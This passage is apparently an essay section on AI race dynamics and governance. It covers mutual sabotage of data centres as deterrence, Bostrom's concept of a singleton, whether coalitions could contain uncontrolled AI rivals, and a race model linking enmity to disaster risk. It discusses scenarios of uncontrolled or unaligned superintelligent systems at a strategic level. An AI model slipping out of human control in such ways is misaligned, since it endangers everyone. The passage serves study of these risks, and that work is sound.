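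Powers can also restrain one another without forming a coalition. According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the United States and China might keep to an agreement because each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. Neither would have a monopoly on power. The threat works only if each country can find the other's data centres and tell what they are doing. It could also start a war.

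Part of the disagreement is about what "singleton" means. Bostrom's definition includes a world with no central government in which everybody follows a moral code that requires favouring others who follow it. If every coalition able to stop uncontrolled AI counts as a singleton, the conclusion is true but hardly alarming. But a singleton in his sense would be beyond challenge and would also control things like taxation and territory. A treaty organisation that inspected large data centres would need none of those powers.

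Whether a handicap would decide who wins therefore depends less on its size than on how many uncontrolled rivals the world could survive. If a single rival could destroy everybody else, enforcement would have to be nearly perfect, and a loose coalition probably couldn't manage that. If defences are strong enough for people to survive a few rivals, a coalition that catches most of them early and contains the rest would be enough.

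A singleton also has dangers. Bostrom points out that when one state goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its refugees or set a better example, but none of this could happen under a bad singleton. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, compares a world with one superintelligence, which has a 10% chance of being aligned, to a world with many, a tenth of which are aligned. People would have a better chance in the second world, because they would have some powerful allies and could join coalitions, as small states do. This assumes that the systems don't all fail in the same way, as they might if developers trained them by the same method.

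Trying to create a singleton by winning the race could make the race more dangerous. Bostrom warns of the risks of imposing a singleton by force while others still have the power to resist. Rivals who expect the winner to rule them permanently have more reason to regard its victory as a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how disastrous a team considers a rival's victory. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of an AI disaster from 42% to 67%.
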